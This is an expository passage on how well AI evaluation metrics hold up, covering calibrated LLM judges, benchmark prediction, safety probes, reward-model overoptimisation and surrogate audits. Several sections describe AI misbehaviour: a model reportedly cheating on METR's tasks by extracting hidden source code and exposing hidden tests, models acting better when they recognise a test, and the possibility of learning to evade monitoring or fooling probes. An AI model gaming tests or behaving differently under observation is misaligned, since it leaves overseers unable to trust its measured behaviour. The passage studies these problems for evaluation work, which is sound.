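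The table shows averages over many sample sizes and shares of labelled answers, with GPT-5's scores taken as the truth. The ranking results cover all five systems, but the error and coverage results leave out the misleading one.

| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true score | 0% | About 95% |

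When all the questions were used and 5% of them were labeled, the calibrated scores ordered 99% of pairs correctly. Scoring all five systems this way cost about one fourteenth as much as having GPT-5 grade everything, not counting the checks in step 4.

Calibration improved the scores much more than the ranking. Four of the ten pairs include the misleading system, which is easy to rank last. If both methods always got those four right, the raw judge ordered 85% of the other six correctly and the calibrated judge 91%.

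The raw judge's intervals never contained the true score because they accounted for the limited number of answers but not for the judge's bias. Even after calibration, intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained the true score only 15% to 52% of the time. The method that worked refitted the curve on up to 2,000 random resamples and added an average residual, as in prediction-powered inference.

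Landesberg and Narayan also tried to score the new systems without using their answers, by reweighting the base system's answers. Even after they smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%, the method ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. One reason is that the base system rarely writes the long texts typical of another system, and smoothing the weights cannot add them. The probabilities used to calculate the weights were also unreliable. A large effective sample size therefore does not by itself show that old cases cover the new setting.

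### The mean-residual test

Three of the four new systems passed the test in step 4. The misleading system failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge rated its answers 0.31 higher on average than GPT-5 did. Its score before correction was probably about 0.48, well below the others' 0.75. Landesberg and Narayan give 0.48 as the corrected score, but then the uncorrected score would be 0.79, which would have put the misleading system first and ruled out the high ranking accuracy.

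The experiment is a weak test of whether the check would catch a realistic failure, because only one system failed and it had been instructed to mislead people. The systems that passed were all Llama models with fairly ordinary instructions.

Another limitation is that the labels came from a language model made by the same company as the judge and given the same instructions. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano both overrate confident answers, the residuals will not show it. As with AIM-NASH, the study tests how well the judge's scores match the labels, but not how well the labels match what users need. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of code quality, acknowledges a similar weakness. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 cases, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39.

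The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. If the judge overrates a system's short answers by 0.1 and underrates its long ones by 0.1, a system that gives equal numbers of both will pass the check. Its score will be wrong for users who mostly ask for short answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the data, but this requires more labels.

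### How many labels the test needs

The standard error of the mean residual is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by √n, where n is the number of labels. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25. With 25 labels, the standard error is 0.05, so a shift of 0.31 is more than six standard errors from zero and almost impossible to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller shift at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs

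n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.25 / shift)²

For a shift of 0.03, this gives about 540 labels. Testing four systems with the stricter threshold that Landesberg and Narayan used raises the number to about 775 per system.

They recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. In this example, 50 labels are enough to detect a shift of 0.10, and 200 are enough for 0.05. With 200 labels, the test would miss a shift of 0.03 about 60% of the time. Some of their default settings are designed to detect differences of 0.02 between systems, so an undetected bias could be larger than the difference the developer wants to measure.

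The test is easier to pass with fewer labels, so it favors developers who check less carefully. A safer test would set the largest acceptable bias in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit. With 100 labels and a mean residual of 0.01, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.06. The system would pass a test for zero bias, because the interval includes zero, but it would fail if the limit were 0.05.

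### Unit tests as labels

Landesberg and Narayan repeated the experiment on programming problems. The label was whether the code passed its *unit tests*, automatic checks of what a program does, so the reference method was not a language model. The judge, GPT-4o mini, estimated the probability that each program would pass. Two of the four new systems failed the mean-residual test. The table gives differences and residuals in percentage points.

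| System | Programs that passed | Difference from base | Mean-residual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (GPT-4o) | 87.4% | – | Used for calibration |
| GPT-4o with expert instructions | 87.2% | −0.2 | Passed |
| GPT-4o with minimal instructions | 87.4% | 0.0 | Passed |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −6.5 | Failed (−6.5) |
| System told to write faulty code | 56.0% | −31.4 | Failed (−28.0) |

They attribute GPT-4o mini's failure to the model favouring its own work, and advise against letting a model judge itself without this check. The advice is sensible, but the failure seems to have a simpler explanation. A judge that can barely tell working code from broken code would produce the same results without favouring itself. GPT-4o mini's mean residual equals its difference from the base system, so the calibrated judge must have given both systems the same average. It also registered only about 3 of the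 31 points by which the faulty code was worse.

The two passes are not evidence of a good judge, because a constant estimate of 87.4% for every program would also have been almost exactly right for those two systems. The mean-residual test can show that a score is correct on average for one system, but a developer comparing systems also needs to know whether the judge's scores change when quality does.

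### Calibration curves and error rates

This is the shrinkage problem from the theory section, because the calibration curve depends on how common good answers were in the calibration data. An alternative is to use the judge's error rates, which may stay the same when good answers become rarer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of bad answers it rejects:

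true share of good answers = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of a system's answers are good, the judge accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the answers. If 90% are good, it accepts 84%. The raw scores are therefore too high for the weak system and too low for the strong one, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. The formula restores both true values: (0.60 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5 and (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.9.

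Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 preference comparisons from Chatbot Arena. When the calibration data had the same balance of outcomes as the test data, both methods' intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but the calibration curve's were nine times narrower. When they changed the balance in the calibration data from about 50% to 30% or 70%, the calibration curve's estimates were off by 0.14, while the average bias of the error-rate method stayed below 0.007.

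The error-rate method needs a fairly good judge, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That figure averaged 0.41 in the preference data but 0.05 in the programming experiment, where an error of one percentage point in the share the judge accepts would change the estimate by 20 points. The method also assumes that the error rates are the same for the new system, which is false if that system's bad answers are more persuasive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this by allowing different error rates for different kinds of output.

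## AI metrics applied to stronger models and used as a goal

Suppose a judge gives accurate average scores for today's AI systems. Next year's systems will probably be better than any in its labelled data, so they will be unfamiliar cases, like the septic patients missing from FloTrac's first database. Developers may also select new systems for their high scores from this judge, or train them to get high scores. This favours systems that the judge scores too high, a problem with no parallel in bedside monitoring.

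### Estimating a benchmark score from 50 questions

Testing a large model on a whole benchmark can take thousands of hours of computing. Researchers therefore try to estimate the full score from the model's answers to a few questions, using a formula fitted to older models that have answered the whole benchmark.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. They first split the models at random, so that those used for fitting resembled those used for testing. They then fitted the methods to the weaker half and tested them on the best 30%. The table gives the average error of three methods in percentage points.

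| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over a random sample of questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the sampled questions | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Corrected prediction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression was the best method for similar models. For stronger models, its error was almost three times that of a plain average, and adding 150 questions barely reduced it. The regression had learned the relation between weak models' results on the sample and their full scores, and that relation did not hold for stronger models. Shrinkage may be part of the reason, since this kind of regression pulls the predicted scores of unusual models towards the average of the old ones.

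The corrected prediction held up better because it works like prediction-powered inference, with predictions based on the older models' results in place of a judge's scores. The residuals come from the new model, so they largely correct for predictions that fit it poorly. Such predictions improve the estimate little, though. The method's error was 13% lower than the plain average's with 50 questions and 2% lower with 200.

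Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking more questions may be just as good, which is sound advice for stronger models. They also say that a random sample of twice the size beats every other method even among similar models, but their own average results contradict this. The plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, compared with 2.7 for the regression with 50.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) confirms the main result. When its methods were fitted to weaker models and tested on the top 30%, a plain random sample did better than all of them except the corrected prediction, and those two differed by less than the margin of error.

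Random sampling is safe but imprecise. If a model gets 80% of all questions right, its score on 50 random ones has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points, which means an average error of about 4.5 points. Chance alone explains nearly all of the 4.6-point error in the table. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also describes random subsets as often good but unstable. This imprecision matters because leading models may be only a few points apart.

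### Probes on unfamiliar requests

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Developers use probes to detect harmful requests or deceptive answers. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes on seven open models to separate a collection of harmful requests from a collection of ordinary ones. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections. On two other collections, which contained only harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 43%, whereas random guessing would have caught half.

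To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model make harmful requests harmless without changing the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When the language model also reworded the requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes evidently responded to phrasing more than to harm. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, almost as good as the probes.

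Each of these probes was trained on only one harmful collection and one harmless one, so it could have learned any difference between the two instead of harmfulness. More varied training data can help a lot. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes for deception in Google's Gemma 3 models. With ordinary training, the probes had an AUC above 0.96 on clean tests but were fragile when the data changed. After training on several writing styles, they averaged about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. This doesn't show that they would catch a new kind of deception, which is a bigger change than a new writing style.

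Length can cause trouble too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Part of the reason is arithmetic, because a common type of probe scores each *token* (a word or part of one) and averages the scores. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags averages above zero:

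- In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (100 − 80) / 100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it.
- In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (100 − 9,980) / 10,000 = −0.99, so it doesn't.

Kramár and colleagues replaced the average token score with the highest token score, or with the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. This improved detection in long prompts without the expense of training on them, but the probes still needed varied training data to handle other changes.

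The developers also had the probe send uncertain cases to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone while using it for less than 10% of requests. But because the language model checks only the cases where the probe is uncertain, it cannot catch an unfamiliar attack that the probe confidently lets through. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

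### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not give a reliable figure for its ability. METR usually measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

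GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR's estimate for the model depends almost entirely on how METR scores runs that involve cheating.

| Scoring of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
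|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several long tasks, which are the informative ones for a strong model. A model that completes nearly every short task could have a horizon of two days or two months, and only results on longer tasks can show which. The second and third estimates lie far beyond the longest task in the set, so they depend on how the fitted curve extends past the data.

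The first and third estimates make opposite assumptions about how the model would have done on those tasks without cheating. The figure of 11.3 hours is about right if it would have failed them all, while the true figure is above 270 hours if it would have passed them all. The truth is presumably in between, but if METR missed some of the cheating, even 11.3 hours could be too high.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible and requires much less precision than a time horizon. But a trend fitted to earlier models can't be used to detect that a new model has departed from it, and the other benchmarks may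 also have been open to cheating.

### Choosing the best of 100

Choosing by a metric tends to favor versions whose readings overstate their quality, and cheating is an extreme case of this. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a system and picks the one with the highest reading. The versions' true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The metric equals true quality plus an unrelated, normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 1.

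- The readings have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41.
- The highest of 100 normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's reading is about 3.5.
- Half of the variance in the readings is error, so the winner's expected true quality is half its reading, or about 1.8.

The metric is unbiased across the 100 versions, but it overstates the winner's quality by about 1.8. The overstatement grows with the number of versions searched. With 10,000 versions, the winner would have a reading of about 5.4 and a true quality of 2.7.

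Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this overstatement a "selection tax". They prove that if the errors average zero and large ones are about as rare as in a normal distribution, the overstatement is at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ is the spread of the errors and N is the number of candidates. For 100 candidates and σ = 1, the limit is 4.3.

Choosing by the metric is still worthwhile here. A random choice would have an average quality of 0 and a choice by a perfect metric would have 2.5, so choosing by the noisy metric achieves about 70% of the possible gain. The developer can also correct the winner's reading by halving it.

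Neither is true if one version exploits a fault in the metric. Suppose the fault adds 10 to the reading of one of the 100 versions without improving its quality. That version will get the highest reading almost every time, but its true quality averages 0, so the developer might as well have chosen at random. The correlation between readings and true quality over all 100 versions falls only from 0.71 to about 0.58, so a developer who looked at the correlation alone would think the metric had become slightly worse.

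Ma and Zhao prove a more extreme version of this. A surrogate can rank the worst available candidate first even when its R² (the share of the variation in the true values that its estimates account for) is arbitrarily close to 1. A surrogate with a very low R² can also rank the best candidate first.

### Training against a metric

Training a model to score well on a metric goes further than using the metric to choose, because training can produce cases that nobody would have found in a random sample. A *reward model* estimates which answers people would prefer. Developers fit it to people's choices between answers, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

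In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when developers optimise a language model too far against a learned reward model. Asking people to judge the outputs at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against those. At first, the language model's scores from both the smaller and the larger reward models rose. With further optimisation, its scores from the smaller models kept rising while its score from the larger one fell.

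For the simplest kind of optimisation, which takes the best of n answers, they fitted the curve

true score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Searching more answers than that would make the chosen ones worse. In the example with normal errors, searching more answers always helped a little, so the fall in true score in Gao's experiment requires errors of another kind, like the trick that adds 10 points.

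In *Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses*, Granley, Relic and Beyeler (2022) encountered the same problem with a surrogate that looked excellent. They were working on implants that restore some sight by stimulating the retina with a grid of 225 electrodes. Given a pattern of stimulation, a known model predicts what a patient will see. They wanted to train a second network, the encoder, to choose the stimulation that would produce a given image.

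The original model was too slow for this, so they trained a neural network to imitate it on 50,000 random stimulation patterns. On held-out patterns, the network's average brightness error was between 0.008 and 0.019, and its images looked nearly identical to the original model's. They then trained one encoder on this surrogate and another on a faster, exact version of the original model. The table shows how often an automatic classifier recognised handwritten digits in the images each encoder's stimulation would produce, relative to the classifier's accuracy on the original digits. The simple rule sets each electrode to the brightness of the matching part of the image.

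| Simulated patient | Surrogate's average error | Encoder trained on the surrogate | Encoder trained on the exact model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 54% | 98% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.019 | 31% | 89% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 20% | 96% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 18% | 95% | 29% |

The encoder trained on the surrogate did worse than the simple rule for all four patients. It chose patterns that scored well on the surrogate but would produce very different images in the original model, often with extreme settings such as high frequency and low amplitude. The surrogate with the smallest error on random patterns led to one of the worst encoders.

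The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the surrogate left out the duration of the electrical pulses, so its encoder could not vary it. But the simple rule did not vary the duration either, and it still did better. The patients were also simulated, and only tests with real patients could show whether the encoder trained on the exact model exploits that model's own errors in the same way.

### Measuring the winners

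If accuracy on random cases cannot reveal the problem, developers have to measure the cases that the metric selects. Ma and Zhao propose this audit:

1. Draw a random set of candidates of the size that will be used in practice.
2. Let the surrogate pick its favourite.
3. Measure that favourite by the reference method.
4. Repeat with new sets, and count how often the favourite falls short.

If 300 such audits find no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Auditing random candidates would take far more measurements, because the candidates the surrogate selects may be the rare ones it overrates. The audit resembles the mean-residual test for LLM judges, except that it samples only the selected candidates.

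Ma and Zhao tested the idea on three computing problems for which the true value of every candidate was known. The largest was a published table of 15,625 neural network designs. In one of the smaller problems, two surrogates built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, the first surrogate's pick was never overrated and the second's always was.

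Ma and Zhao then compared 432 surrogates. A version of the audit correlated at 0.89 to 0.99 with how much quality was lost by trusting the surrogate's choice. R² correlated fairly well with this loss on the two smaller problems, at 0.59 to 0.80, but only at 0.33 to 0.38 on the neural network designs. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that the audit's highest correlations are partly due to a long audit simulating actual use. With a more practical 120 rounds, the audit's correlation was still 0.80 to 0.94.

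Prediction intervals have the same problem. Conformal limits that should have failed for at most 20% of random candidates failed for up to 99% of the winners, because selected winners are not exchangeable with the random cases used to set the limits.

Surrogates can save many measurements when developers use them only to propose candidates and then measure each winner. For the neural network designs, this method found a design in the top 1% with 25 times fewer measurements than random search, or 14 times fewer if the measurements used to train and audit the surrogate are spread over 100 designs. A smarter search without a surrogate might have narrowed the gap. The final measurement matters because a surrogate can overestimate the winner's score. In one of the smaller problems, a surrogate fitted only to poor candidates predicted a score of 0.43 for the candidate it selected, but the true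 score was 0.34.

The risk also appears in physical experiments. A materials project reported that its automated laboratory had made dozens of new compounds that models had ranked as promising. Ma and Zhao cite later examinations of the same evidence, which concluded that most of the claimed new compounds were misidentified or already known.

The audit applies to one surrogate and one source of candidates. When the source is a language model in training, it changes with every update, so last week's audit of the reward model may no longer hold. Developers would have to keep asking people to label fresh answers from the current model. If the reward model supplied those labels, the audit would only compare it with itself. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a search that treats predictions as measurements becomes certain of the wrong answer without making any real measurements.

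### When a model can recognise a test

All these checks depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as in real use. A model that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each, and the test result is then poor evidence of how it behaves in real use. This is another case of relation shift, because the same test score goes with different behaviour outside the test.

Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 5% of real jobs, but recognises 80% of tests and follows the rules in those. The measured rate will be 0.2 × 5% = 1%. Running ten times as many tests will make this estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. A second model that takes forbidden shortcuts in 2% of real jobs and never recognises a test will score 2%, so the tests will also wrongly rank the first model as better.

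METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR does not say how often this happened or whether it changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can correct the results as in the example. The model cheated quite openly, which somewhat reassures METR because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR adds that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

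More tests of the same kind cannot settle which explanation is right. Records of real use can help, and OpenAI found incidents of misconduct by the model when it monitored its own staff's use of it. But METR says an outside evaluator would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to check whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitoring. METR's report can also give only limited assurance because OpenAI had to approve the text, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

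### Whether metrics can still rank systems

Defenders of these metrics can reply that users often need only a ranking, and that a large enough improvement will show up in almost any test. Even a metric that is half noise can help users choose a version, as the example of the 100 versions shows.

A model that does well on many benchmarks will usually do well on another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a large collection of AI benchmarks in which a model's missing scores can be estimated from its other scores with a median error of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for guessing each benchmark's average. *Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) builds on the same regularity. It notes that accuracy on the line, which links only two tasks, fails in most realistic settings, but a model that beats another on every benchmark in a set also tends to beat it on a new task. When neither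 model is better on all of them, the user needs some data from the new task to choose.

Rankings can also hold when the target changes. Ma and Zhao fitted surrogates to the accuracy of neural network designs on one image dataset, then checked the selected designs on two others. The selected designs were still better than about 87% of all designs.

The scores missing from the Harbor collection were chosen at random, so the exercise corresponds only to the easier case of similar models in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's study. The estimates were also much worse for some benchmarks, with median errors of 22 points for ResearchCodeBench and 20 for FinanceAgent. Judging by their names, these two are closer to professional work than most benchmarks, so a general score may be a poor guide to performance at work. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that a score of 90% rarely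 means success on 90% of the real tasks a benchmark is named after, partly because its makers choose tasks that are easy to collect and to check automatically. Developers then find the simplest way to raise the score, which has often not required the ability people had in mind. This argument is based on experience rather than measurement, but it fits what METR saw.

A distortion shared by all systems preserves their ranking only if it affects them about equally, and cheating affects some systems more than others. When cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was, according to Transformer, about the same as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shorter than that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success made Sol's estimate more than 20 times as long.
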